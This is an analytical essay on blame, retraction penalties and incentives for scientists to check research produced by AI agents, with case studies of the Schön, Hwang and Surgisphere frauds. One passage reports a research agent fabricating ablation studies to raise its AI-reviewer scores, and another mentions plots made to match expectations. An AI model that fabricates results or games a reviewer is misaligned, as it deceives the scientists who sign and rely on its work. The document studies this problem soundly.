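Suppose the errors are hard to find, so that careful supervisors catch only 35% of them. A false paper gets past a careful supervisor 19.5% of the time and past a careless one 21% of the time. The belief stays at 0.79. Readers still think checking was the scientist's job, but they cannot tell a scientist who checked and missed the error from one who did not check.

The agent's error rate does not affect either result, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels. Both results depend on the proportion of errors that a careful supervisor misses compared with a careless one. The careful supervisor misses one-seventh as many in the first case and nearly as many in the second. So if readers think a careful person would have caught the problem, a scientist cannot escape blame by pointing out that everybody knows agents are unreliable.

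Readers blame the supervising scientist only if they believe that checking was the scientist's job and that a proper check would probably have caught the error. Philosophers put similar conditions on responsibility. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists some causal control over the outcome and a duty regarding it among the necessary conditions. Journals can create the duty by making authors fully responsible for AI output. They have less control over whether a check would succeed, and in practice checks may catch well under 90% of errors.

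These examples describe readers' beliefs, which can't be converted into citation losses because nobody has measured how far a reader's opinion of someone has to fall before they stop citing them. The falls in the model are also far larger than the 5–20% changes in citations that most studies report. The model helps show what blame depends on, but it doesn't estimate what a scientist would lose.

### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

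Experiments have tested whether real people reason like this. Most so far concern banks, offices and lawsuits, but they cover the parts of the model that matter here.

Some people blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. About 36% of them gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

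Jurors often gave some of the AI's share to someone other than the company that deployed it. For example, three jurors had all started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One gave the company the whole 15%. Another scaled up everybody's share roughly in proportion, which left the user with 41%. The third raised the user to 45% and the victim to 25%, and lowered the company's share. The user's share rose noticeably in 48 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Excluding increases from proportional scaling, it rose in only 16 of 95.

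Journals put readers in a similar position to these jurors, since the AI cannot be an author or answer for the paper. The company that made the agent isn't on the byline either, so the signer seems the natural person to take the AI's share of the blame. But readers of a retraction notice don't have to assign exactly 100% of the fault, as the jurors did. They can decide that agents make things up and think no worse of anyone.

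### More blame beside a machine

People blame a human team member more when the other member is an AI than when it is another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as falsifying clients' financial information, with no hint of which member was at fault. They then divided responsibility between the members on a 100-point slider. When participants judged someone else's team, they gave the human employee about 65 points if the teammate was an AI and 51 to 55 if the teammate was another person. Participants who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility themselves when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points across the experiments.

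A good part of the gap seems to arise because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague would. How serious the mistake was made no detectable difference. The researchers did not preregister these experiments, but the result came out the same way each time.

Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, found something similar with a task closer to research. They gave 341 business students in Singapore a spreadsheet from a colleague called Alex, who had had help with the formulas from either ChatGPT or a friend. Half of the spreadsheets contained obvious mistakes. The students held Alex more responsible after help from ChatGPT (5.20 against 4.87), and those who held Alex more responsible punished bad work more in their evaluations. But the implied extra penalty is only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The mistakes were also things like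 misspelled months and impossible values, which anyone would have caught by looking, so in the model's terms the catch rate was high and readers knew it.

### More autonomy, less blame for the human

These two experiments suggest that working with an AI exposes the human to more blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found conditions under which it exposes the human to less. In its stories, an AI steals money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose the method, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. The ratings changed little when the AI also chose the goal.

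In both sets of results, people blamed whoever seemed to have had the choice. Participants in the bank-loan experiments saw the AI as a constrained tool, so they blamed the human. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had made its own decision. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants still judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing.

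A scientist who gives an agent a research question and gets back a finished paper is much more like the user who asked for money than the user who ordered the hacking. This suggests that the signer's share of the blame shrinks as agents take over more of the work, which would weaken the argument. But Carro and Lagnado's user had no duty to supervise and had not signed anything, whereas an author has publicly accepted responsibility for the result.

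Failing to do one's duty seems to attract blame. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, gave participants stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine both acted independently. In two of the studies, participants assigned more blame to whichever had broken a norm than to one that had followed it, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. If scientists came to see signing without checking as breaking a norm, they would blame a signer who had not checked, even if the agent had fabricated the data.

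People may also be too ready to assume that a human could have stepped in. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if the person had the option of taking over, even without the time or ability to use it, as in a self-driving car that is about to crash. A supervising scientist can nearly always open the files, so readers may assume that an error was easy to find when it was not. In the model, blame depends on the catch rate readers imagine, and the real rate affects it only if they know it.

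### What is known about research

The closest experiment on research involved no error. Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, asked 402 Americans about a distinguished senior researcher who had delegated part of a project to either a PhD student or a language model such as ChatGPT, and had thanked the helper in the acknowledgments. Participants trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects when the helper was a language model, by 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. They also expected the results to be less accurate. The pattern held for every stage of research they rated, from generating ideas to analysing the results.

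In the model's terms, the scientist's reputation would start below 0.80, before anything had gone wrong. But the participants were members of the public judging the language models of 2023. Niszczota and Conway note that people might object less as language models improve, and that editors and other scientists might have different views.

*GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, surveyed 94 researchers on who is mainly responsible for the accuracy of a paper's references. 86 said the authors, and only two said the developers of AI tools. Authors probably couldn't shift much of the blame to developers, although in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants saw the user as less of a cause when the developer was mentioned. References are also easy to look up. A hallucinated reference, which is a language model's citation of a work that doesn't exist, therefore meets both conditions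 for blame about as well as any error could.

Invented experiments are a harder case. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed), the agent writing the paper often made up the missing studies, and its review scores improved. Reviewers could not reliably detect this, and the human author could do so only by checking all of the result files by hand. Readers who know this might blame the author severely, as the only person who could have caught it, or might forgive them for skipping such tedious work. None of the experiments above asked scientists to judge someone who signed a false paper written by an agent, so it is hard to say which reaction is more common.

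Readers can make allowances for an AI agent's role only if they know about it. Niszczota and Conway worry that researchers will underreport their use of AI because disclosing it loses them trust. A scientist who doesn't disclose it avoids that loss, but if the journal retracts the paper, readers will treat the errors as the scientist's own. This is the scientist's worst position in the illustrative model, with a belief of 0.29 after the retraction.

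## When a threatened loss makes checking worthwhile

The argument's third premise is that fear of the loss makes people check. But even a coauthor who would suffer badly from a retraction may sensibly skip the check if the paper is probably fine or nobody is likely to discover its errors. Human teams are a good first test of the premise because the usual defence of the penalty is about them.

### The checking condition

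Suppose a signer can check a paper once before submission and will repair any error the check finds. A signer who cares only about their own costs has to weigh six quantities:

- e, the chance that the paper contains a serious error
- d, the catch rate
- p, the chance that a missed error later comes to light and people hold it against the signer
- L, what the signer then loses
- r, the cost of repairing an error once the signer knows about it
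- c, the cost of the check

Without a check, the expected cost is e·p·L. With a check, the signer always pays c, pays r if the check finds an error, and can still lose L if it misses one. The expected cost is then c + e·d·r + e·(1 − d)·p·L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

e·d·(p·L − r) > c

The signer's exposure is p·L. A check can save the signer at most that exposure minus the cost of the repair, and only if it finds an error.

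In an invented example, a paper has a 30% chance of a serious error, and a 20-hour check would find 60% of such errors. Repairing one takes 10 hours. A signer blamed for a false paper would lose 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work. Checking is then worthwhile if 0.18 × (1,000p − 10) > 20, where p is the chance that the signer is blamed for an error left in the paper. This means p must be above about 12%.

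Suppose a trusted colleague did the work, and only 2% of that colleague's papers contain a serious error. Even if every missed error were eventually discovered, the check would save 12 hours on average but take 20. Even then, the loss would have to be nearly 1,700 hours, most of a year's work, before checking this colleague saved more time than it took. The penalty therefore gives people little reason to check the coauthors they trust, who are usually the ones they choose to work with.

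A signer has more reason to check a research agent's work than a colleague's, because agents make more errors. At the rates in the example, an agent's paper is 15 times as likely to be wrong as the colleague's. But because agents are unreliable, readers may blame the signer less for an error, which would lower the signer's exposure. If errors take little work to fix, checking the agent is still worth more than checking the colleague unless the exposure falls below a fifteenth of what it is for the colleague's paper.

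### When it pays not to know

Some errors cannot be repaired. If somebody invented the data, the signer may have to give up the paper, and r is then the paper's full value. Suppose that value is 200 hours and p is 10%. The exposure is only 100 hours, so a self-interested signer is better off not knowing, even if the check takes no time. The signer could check, find the fabrication and submit the paper anyway, but would then be a party to fraud and have more to lose if it came out.

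*Optimal Culpability in Research Teams* (Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas, 2024) models the choice of whether to check a coauthor's work as a game. A junior scientist may commit fraud, and a senior one can't see whether he has. She can walk away from the project, sign without checking, or check. If the check raises suspicion, she drops the project. A more accurate check takes more resources.

Her best choice depends on how likely she thinks fraud is. Suppose an honest project would gain her 0.3 in the model's units and a fraudulent one would lose her 0.3 on average. She should sign without checking if she puts the chance of fraud below 35%, check if it is between 35% and 65%, and walk away if it is above 65%. The 0.3 is illustrative, but the order of the three choices holds generally.

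Whether the senior scientist checks also depends on whom the rules punish. If they punish only the fraudster and people who knew about the fraud, she never checks, because not knowing fully protects her. If they punish her whether or not she knew, she may check, but only if a fraudulent paper would leave her worse off on average, allowing for the chance that nobody ever detects it. Dömötör and colleagues conclude that punishing the innocent senior scientist heavily is the most promising way to raise the share of research that is honest. Such punishment is hard to reconcile with fairness, but when colleagues readily forgive a coauthor for not knowing, they also weaken the coauthor's reason to find out.

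The game changes if the junior scientist is an AI agent. In the human version, the junior scientist commits less fraud when he expects better checks. A harsher penalty for the senior scientist therefore makes her checks more accurate but less frequent, since there is less fraud to find. An agent would not become more reliable in response to better checks. The senior scientist could still catch its errors, and a harsher penalty would not make her check less often.

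### How likely a false paper is to be found out

Retractions are rare. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers. It also cites an annual rate that passed 0.2% in 2022, when large batches of retractions pushed it up. The Walrus, in an article on the spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt, cites *Nature*'s count of more than 10,000 retractions in 2023.

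These rates cover all papers, most of which presumably don't deserve retraction, whereas p is the share of false papers that get caught. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, estimated in the same article that journals should be retracting at least ten times as many papers as they do. If he is right, they retract at most about one in ten of the papers that deserve it, which would put p at 10% or less, just under the 12% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the example.

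This is a rough figure for an average paper. A critic can embarrass an author without getting the paper retracted, and flaws are probably much more likely to be found in a prominent paper with public data than in an obscure one without. A low retraction rate is not necessarily reassuring. Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia argue in *Above a Swamp* that poor work may go undetected in a field because nobody is verifying it.

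The loss also tends to come late. Pruitt and Kate Laskowski published a paper together in 2014 and another in 2016, and the journals retracted both in 2020. *The Business School Scandal That Just Keeps Getting Bigger* (Engber, 2024) describes a 2016 psychology paper whose authors asked for a retraction in August 2023. The journal published the retraction in October 2024, eight years after the paper came out. One of the authors, Juliana Schroeder, had taken her evidence to Harvard Business School. She says the school declined to investigate because it does not respond to allegations made more than six years after the event.

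People usually care less about a loss the further away it is. If the signer in the example discounts the future by 5% a year, a loss of 1,000 hours in eight years counts as about 677 today, and the break-even p rises from 12% to 18%. A postdoc who needs publications to get a job within two years may discount the future far more steeply.

### Many authors

When a paper has ten authors, each can leave the checking to the others. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that people who share the proceeds of joint work do too little of it when nobody can observe individual effort. Each person does all of their own work but receives only part of the benefit. He also showed that a penalty on the whole team can sometimes solve the problem. A retraction looks a little like such a penalty, because each author's loss doesn't shrink as the number of authors grows.

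Even if each author faces the full loss, they would still prefer that somebody else did the checking. In the earlier example with p at 20%, a check takes 20 hours and saves a lone signer 34.2. In a team of identical authors who check independently, checking and not checking are equally worthwhile for each author only if the others together miss an error about 58% of the time (20 divided by 34.2). That figure is the same for any number of authors, so in a larger team each one is less likely to check.

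With two authors, each checks 69% of the time and an error survives 34% of the time. With ten, each checks about 10% of the time and an error survives 55% of the time. A lone author would always check and would miss 40% of errors, so errors survive more often with ten authors than with one. A team can avoid this by making one person responsible for the check. A scientist who is the only human author of an agent's paper can't leave the check to anyone else, which counts in favour of the argument.

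The 2016 psychology paper is an example of many authors missing an error. Its seven authors reported that a small ritual calmed students before they sang karaoke. Schroeder had put the data online soon after publication. In one file, the last of three heart-rate measurements rose steadily across more than 100 consecutive students, a pattern that real heart rates don't follow. According to Engber, the authors called for a retraction only after Schroeder audited the paper in 2023. They may have missed the error because they trusted one another, rather than because each left the checking to the others.

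### Many papers

Agents also let scientists sign far more papers. Each additional paper takes another 20 hours to check, but a scientist can lose a career only once. The table therefore counts the 1,000-hour loss at most once, however many papers prove false. It uses the example's numbers, with p at 20%.

| Papers signed | Expected cost in hours, none checked | Expected cost in hours, all checked |
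|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 46 |
| 10 | 461 | 434 |
| 20 | 710 | 821 |
| 50 | 955 | 1,793 |

Checking stops being worthwhile at about 13 papers. With 50, the scientist will almost certainly suffer the loss without checking any and will probably suffer it even after checking them all, so checking takes a lot of work and gives little protection. Checking only some of the papers doesn't help, because in this model the scientist can always expect to lose the least time by checking all or none. A larger loss raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If L is 10,000 hours, checking is worthwhile for 50 papers but not for 100.

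This probably overstates the problem, because a first retraction seldom ends a senior career. Jin and colleagues found that when several retracted papers had only one author in common, that author lost many citations, so a second or third retraction can still do damage. The scientist could also sign fewer papers, but someone who uses agents to publish more is unlikely to choose that.

### Harsher penalties and fewer readers who check

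Raising L may cause p to fall, which could weaken the effect on coauthors' checking. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models an author who can fake results and a reader who decides whether to examine the published paper. Because examining it takes effort, the reader has less reason to do so if fraud is rare.

In the simplest games of this kind, readers check just often enough that authors gain nothing on average by cheating. If cheating would gain an author g, the chance of exposure is p, and the penalty is L, then p·L equals g. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the chance of exposure, and p·L stays the same. A coauthor deciding whether to check would have no more reason to do so than before.

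In Lacetera and Zirulia's full model, as Hussinger and Pellens summarise it, harsher punishment can deter authors from cheating but may also weaken the incentive to check for fraud. More checking by editors can have a similar effect, because readers then check less themselves. The model also predicts that fraud is more common in incremental research but more often detected in radical research, and that star scientists are more likely to publish fraudulent work and less likely to be caught. Therefore, p would be particularly low for a star scientist who signs an incremental paper.

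The model leaves out innocent mistakes, and readers probably don't adjust their scrutiny this precisely. Some people who find bad data do it because they enjoy it or are angry, and they would probably continue if penalties doubled. The effect is probably real but weaker than in the model. It is still a reason to doubt that doubling the penalty would make coauthors twice as keen to check.

### Reporting an error after publication

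After a paper is published, a coauthor who finds an error can no longer fix it quietly. They can say nothing and face an expected loss of p·L, or report it and face whatever loss a self-reported retraction brings. If reporting the error brought as large a loss as being exposed, a self-interested coauthor would never report it, because an unreported error might never be found.

Hussinger and Pellens find that misconduct cases damage even uninvolved collaborators. They argue that this spillover penalty has a serious drawback, because it gives scientists very little incentive to blow the whistle on one another. Someone who expects colleagues to suspect them of complicity will prefer to say nothing. The penalty might then encourage checks before publication but concealment afterwards.

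The best reply is Lu and colleagues' finding that self-reported errors seem to reduce citations very little. If reporting has no downside, a coauthor should report whenever p is above zero. Daniel Bolnick, who edited *The American Naturalist*, recalls in *17 months* (Bolnick, 2021) that he once retracted a paper of his own over a coding mistake, publicised the retraction himself, and felt that it did his career no harm.

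Laskowski told Times Higher Education in *'This might tank my career'* (2023) that she had feared for her career when she exposed the problems in her papers with Pruitt, but that other scientists supported her. However, authors with an innocent explanation are the most willing to come forward, and people with more to hide could not count on the same support.

Scientists who report problems can also face legal threats, lost time and suspicion, which citation counts don't measure. In early 2020, three groups of Pruitt's coauthors told Bolnick that they wanted a retraction or correction in his journal, but stopped pursuing it after receiving letters from Pruitt's lawyer. Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher uses legal threats, public records requests to prevent retractions* (2020) covers the same campaign, in which Pruitt also used public records laws to request coauthors' and editors' emails.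 Schroeder wrote that one retraction took her hundreds of hours. After she found problems in a second paper, based on a study she had overseen herself, people suspected her of tampering with the data, which she denies.

A scientist can more easily report a made-up result when it came from an agent than when it came from a human colleague. The report won't ruin a friend or endanger a junior colleague's career, and an agent can't take legal action. The objection about whistleblowing is therefore weaker for agent-made papers, provided that the scientist expects colleagues to treat the report as honest rather than as proof of negligence.

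### Audits after a scandal

Coauthors who checked after a scandal are much easier to find than coauthors who checked before one. Pruitt often supplied the data for other people's papers on spider behaviour, and his university, McMaster, later concluded that he had fabricated and falsified data. Noa Pinter-Wollman had published almost 20 papers with him. Pennisi (2020), in *Spider biologist denies suspicions of widespread data fraud in his animal personality research*, reports that within two weeks of the first retraction she was writing programs to search his data for duplicates and unnatural sequences, and had found three papers she wanted to retract. She called it "the type of forensics that I never imagined I would have to do".

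Other coauthors did the same. In *Notes on two recent publications*, Purcell (2020) announced that she and her coauthors were posting the raw data for a 2016 paper and checking it carefully. Bolnick asked the coauthors of all Pruitt's papers in his journal to examine their data. He also asked Florence Débarre, a scientist from outside the field, to look, and within a week she had sent him a detailed evaluation of 17 papers. So such a check can take fairly little time for someone who is good at it and already suspicious.

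In 2023, Harvard Business School placed Francesca Gino, a professor who studied dishonesty, on leave over allegations of data fraud, which she denies. Six of her coauthors, including Schroeder, organised a larger audit called the Many Co-Authors project, which Bazerman, Minson and colleagues describe in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*. The organisers contacted the 143 people who had written 138 papers with her and asked, study by study, whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data. If she had, or if the coauthor didn't know, they also asked whether the coauthor had ever had the raw data. The possible answers included "never" and "don't know if ever had", according to Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research, the Many Co-Authors Project Could Provide Clarity*.

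That question comes close to measuring whether coauthors could have checked beforehand. But someone who had the file may never have opened it. Many Co-Authors also warns that it did not vet the answers before publishing them.

The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard Business School Professor Francesca Gino's Research Collaborators Launch 'Many Co-Authors Project'* (2023) that 111 of the 143 had completed the questionnaire by November 2023. One of them had doubts about taking part but thought that refusing "would be perceived as an admission of guilt", because the website showed who had and hadn't shared data. Filling in a questionnaire is also much less work than an audit. Schroeder went back through all seven of her papers with Gino. In a diet study, she found 15 women listed in the wrong group, and correcting this made the effect disappear. She told Engber that everyone could have done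 the same but "people didn't".

These reactions fit the checking condition. A scandal raises both e, because the colleague now looks unreliable, and p, because critics are already going through the papers. If e rises to 50% and p to 90%, the check in the example would be worth 267 hours instead of a few. A threatened loss can evidently make some people check when it is close and visible. The audits are poor evidence about what people do before a scandal, when the loss is remote. Besides fearing a loss, many of the auditors wanted to correct the record or protect junior colleagues.

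### Checking before publication

None of the studies of retraction penalties measured how often coauthors examine one another's data before putting their names on a paper. Surveys of research misconduct don't measure this either, because they mostly cover what scientists have done or witnessed. Lacetera and Zirulia cite one in which about 10% of respondents had seen misconduct, but that doesn't show how many had looked for it. A direct test would compare how often coauthors examine one another's data before and after a retraction in their field, and apparently nobody has run one.

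Lena Grinsted, who collected spiders with Pruitt in India, thought his results looked too good and reran the analysis. According to The Walrus, she found that none of the associations he had reported were true. When she warned colleagues about his work, some thought she was overstepping, and Pruitt told people that she had plagiarised him. She seems to have checked because the results puzzled her, not because she feared a retraction.

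Laskowski also looked at Pruitt's data before publishing, but missed the repeated values. She writes in *What to do when you don't trust your data anymore* that she plotted the data in all the standard ways and saw good variation and no strange outliers. Years later, after a colleague asked about repeated values, she found that duplication affected 73% of the observations in one dataset, with whole sequences of numbers recurring down to hundredths of a second. Her original check was a real one, but it had almost no chance of catching this kind of fabrication.

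She thinks she could have caught it only by assuming that her collaborator was untrustworthy. Asking a colleague for the original data sheets can sound like an accusation, but a scientist can search an agent's files for invented numbers without offending anyone. Checking an agent should therefore be easier than checking a colleague, even when both take the same amount of time.

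## Senior scientists who signed results they had not examined

A scientist who signs an AI agent's paper is in much the same position as a professor who signs a colleague's work without having seen it done. In three famous cases, established scientists with large reputations at stake signed such work, and the results proved false or impossible to verify. Inquiry reports and retraction notices show fairly well what each of them had seen before signing.

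### Batlogg and Schön

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, reported that organic materials could work as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Bertram Batlogg, a distinguished physicist who led Schön's research group, signed many of the papers. In May 2002, after physicists noticed that figures in different papers matched, Bell Labs appointed a committee to investigate. *Report of the Investigation Committee* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 alleged cases the committee examined.

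Schön had built the devices, made the measurements and processed the data almost entirely alone, with materials others supplied. No coauthor or colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results.

Besides reading the text, Batlogg asked for additional data and experimental details at the time, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). He later wrote that Schön had answered his questions satisfactorily, but this meant relying on the person he would have needed to suspect.

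Batlogg could have visited Schön's old laboratory at the University of Konstanz in Germany, which housed the machine that applied a crucial insulating layer to the devices. Other physicists found it hard to understand why he never did. He could also have asked for the raw data. By the time the committee asked, Schön had deleted nearly all of it, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and no working device was left to test.

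Some of the fabrication was detectable without raw data. In an early electronic draft of one paper, the committee found the numbers behind a graph of superconductivity in a polymer. Two of the curves were supposed to be separate measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Anyone with those numbers and a spreadsheet could have discovered this, but only if they had thought to divide one curve by the other.

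The people who did make such comparisons were not Schön's coauthors. *Engineering Ethics* credits several anonymous researchers at Bell Labs, who told the Princeton physicist Lydia Sohn what they had noticed. She and Paul McEuen of Cornell then found duplicated data in six papers. Bell Labs managers had heard about problems with Schön's work the previous autumn but attributed them to sloppiness.

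The committee cleared every coauthor of misconduct. Deciding whether they had met their professional responsibilities was much harder, because the committee could find no accepted standard and had to draw up some minimal principles of its own. It rejected the view that each author is responsible for the whole of a joint project, and considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. It decided that the coauthors had mostly done enough, but felt unqualified to resolve one case.

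*Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) describes Batlogg's case. The committee accepted that he had acted properly once others raised explicit concerns, but questioned whether he had been critical enough before then, since he must have known how much attention such extraordinary results would attract.

Bell Labs fired Schön. Batlogg had moved to ETH Zürich before the scandal and still worked there after the report came out. He seems to have faced criticism but no formal penalty. John Singleton, an Oxford physicist, told Farrar that if one of his own postdocs had produced such novel results, he would have joined the postdoc in the lab that same night. Batlogg admitted that he had trusted Schön too much and promised to check more strictly in future.

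### Schatten and Hwang

A university panel was less forgiving in a later case. In 2005, *Science* published a paper by Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University and 24 coauthors, who reported 11 lines of embryonic stem cells cloned from patients. Hwang's university later found that the cloned lines did not exist. The last author was Gerald Schatten, a reproductive biologist in Pittsburgh. A University of Pittsburgh panel examined his part in the paper in its *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006).

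Schatten wrote every draft of the paper but produced none of the data. On 1 January 2005, he emailed Hwang a detailed list of what the figures should contain, and two weeks later the two men drafted the paper. Hwang began sending the data only in late January, mostly as finished tables and figures, so Schatten was fitting results he had not seen anyone produce into a paper he had already outlined. Schwartz was in a similar position when Claude gave him plots that matched his expectations.

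Schatten did once insist on seeing the images of tumours that were meant to show that the cells could form many kinds of tissue. But the panel thought he had missed other warning signs. He did not ask why some data had changed between two versions of the same table. When Hwang told him in mid-January that some cells had been contaminated, he accepted Hwang's assurance that this was a minor nuisance. He could have worked out from the dates alone that if Hwang's team had needed to start new lines then, they could not have grown and analysed them by 15 March, when Schatten submitted the paper.

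A footnote in the paper stressed that all the experiments had taken place in Korea, and Schatten took this to mean he could not inspect the raw data. The panel spoke to people who had advised him and could not confirm that he was barred from doing so. As they understood the rules, these mainly restricted spending federal money and bringing human embryonic stem cells into Pennsylvania, so he could have flown to Korea and looked through a microscope.

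A visit might not have exposed the fraud. A former member of Hwang's group testified that he had received pairs of tubes for DNA tests, labeled as one sample from the patient and one from the cloned line, and that both samples in each pair came from the same source. A visitor who asked for the test results would have seen a perfect match.

Schatten also signed a cover letter saying that all the authors had read and approved the manuscript. The panel thought that probably only a few of the 25 had read it before submission, and it could not rule out that more readers would have exposed the fraud.

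Former members of Hwang's laboratory and independent DNA tests obtained by a Korean broadcaster's investigative affiliate exposed the fraud. Schatten heard direct testimony on 10 December that most of the lines did not exist, and two days later he wrote to *Science* to start a retraction.

The panel found no evidence that Schatten had known about the fabrication, but it held him responsible for the whole manuscript, including the truth of the data, because of the benefits he had received. Being senior author had improved his reputation and his chances of funding, and he had accepted $40,000 in honoraria from Hwang within 15 months. The panel found that he had "shirked these responsibilities" and called this "research misbehavior", a lesser offence than misconduct. It recommended that the university take corrective or disciplinary action in proportion to the offence.

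The university's public statement was much milder, and the text in BioSpace's *Research Integrity Panel Finds That Dr. Gerald Schatten Committed No Scientific Misconduct* mentions only "shortcomings". Schatten remained a tenured professor and an active researcher, according to TribLive's *Pitt says scientist shirked duty*. He had also used the discredited work to help win a $16.1 million federal grant, and TribLive's editorial *The Schatten affair* complained that neither the university nor the funder seemed likely to hinder him.

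### Mehra and the Surgisphere database

Mandeep Mehra, who directed a heart disease centre at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was the first author rather than the last on two papers about Covid-19 patients in 2020. The data came from Surgisphere, a company founded by his coauthor Sapan Desai. The second paper, in *The Lancet*, covered more than 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals and linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths and dangerous heart rhythms. Offord's *The Surgisphere Scandal* describes how the company's work influenced health policy internationally and halted major clinical trials within weeks.

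Mehra had met Desai through another coauthor. He says in a statement that Desai conducted the analyses and that "these were provided to me". His hospital later placed the statement above its original press release, *No Improvement in Death Rate for COVID-19 Patients who Received Hydroxychloroquine* (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2020). *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), the retraction notice for the first paper, confirms that not all the authors had access to the raw data.

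He could have compared the results with public figures. Critics pointed out that five Australian hospitals in the study had supposedly reported more coronavirus deaths than the entire continent, according to Pain News Network's *Study Critical of Hydroxychloroquine Withdrawn by Medical Journal*. Axios' *Medical journal retracts study that fueled hydroxychloroquine concerns* (2020) notes that it was also unclear how the company could have made data-sharing agreements with more than 600 hospitals.

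In this case too, outsiders raised concerns, and more than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter calling for independent validation, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. Mehra and two coauthors then commissioned an audit, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients, and the auditors withdrew. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) therefore told readers they could no longer vouch for the data, but they did not say that Desai had invented it.

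All this happened within two weeks of the *Lancet* paper's publication. If Mehra had asked for the full dataset before submitting the papers, Surgisphere might well have refused him too, which would have given him good reason not to sign.

The clearest statements about Mehra's duty to check come from Mehra himself, not from an inquiry. He wrote that researchers are responsible for making sure their data sources meet high standards, that he had not done enough to ensure this source was appropriate, and that he was truly sorry. After the retractions, The Hospitalist still described him as the holder of a distinguished chair at the hospital.

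### A lot to lose and little checking

All three men had a lot to lose, but none of them made a check before publication that could have exposed the problem. The threat of a damaged reputation therefore sometimes fails to make scientists check, even when the potential loss is large. Three cases that are famous because checking failed can't show how often the threat works. When a professor asks for the raw data, finds that it is fake and drops the paper, there is no retraction and usually no news story.

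Trust probably explains much of the failure to check, since even a ruinous loss gives signers little reason to check a colleague whose honesty they take for granted. Christian Kloc, who grew crystals for Schön, told Physics Today that he had probably trusted Schön too much. But Kloc sends crystals to groups around the world and cannot watch every measurement they make.

An extraordinary result should make a signer more suspicious, but it also makes the paper more valuable. Schatten had a lot to lose if his paper with Hwang proved false, but he also stood to gain a lot from it. He nominated Hwang for a Nobel Prize, and the panel thought he had joined the project partly for the reputation it would bring him.

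Schatten tried to protect his reputation afterwards. He told the panel in his first interview that he had carefully considered whether to accept the role of senior author, but in his second he denied having held it. The panel called this disingenuous and saw it as part of his deliberate effort to distance himself from Hwang. Evidently, the threat of blame can make scientists disown a paper they signed even if it did not make them check it.

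### Mostly regretted, seldom punished

Batlogg and Mehra apologised or admitted fault for failing to check, but only Schatten received a formal finding against him. All three kept senior positions, at least in the short term. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that eminent authors lose little, although these documents don't show whether other scientists cited the three men less or stopped inviting them to collaborate.

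Senior authors are sometimes treated more severely. The Scientist's *Broadcasting misconduct* describes a cancer vaccine study at Göttingen in Germany, where a university commission blamed only a researcher called Kugler for the manipulated data. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, overruled the commission and held the department head and senior author, Rolf-Hermann Ringert, responsible for the misconduct.

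Whether a committee faults a coauthor may depend on what counts as normal practice. Beasley and colleagues cleared Schön's coauthors partly because the coauthors' laboratory practices were accepted in their fields. A committee that applied the same test to agent-made papers would find it hard to fault a scientist for approving results without checking them if most of the field did the same.

After the Schön inquiry, the physicist W. F. Brinkman argued that some coauthors may not be responsible for a paper's faults, but that there is always a senior author who must take responsibility. The Pittsburgh panel asked its university to write the duties of senior and corresponding authors into its guidelines. Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer files and to post manuscripts on an internal server for colleagues to comment on. Such requirements would help coauthors who wanted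 to check the results, even if they had little fear of a retraction.

### Where an agent differs from a deceitful colleague

Evidence is much easier to preserve when an agent does the work. Schön deleted his files, Hwang's group passed off duplicate samples as separate ones, and Surgisphere withheld its database. A scientist who runs an agent on their own systems can keep the code, the data and the logs of every command, and can often rerun the analysis. Batlogg would have had to travel to Germany to see what Schön was doing, while a scientist supervising an agent may only need to open the saved files.

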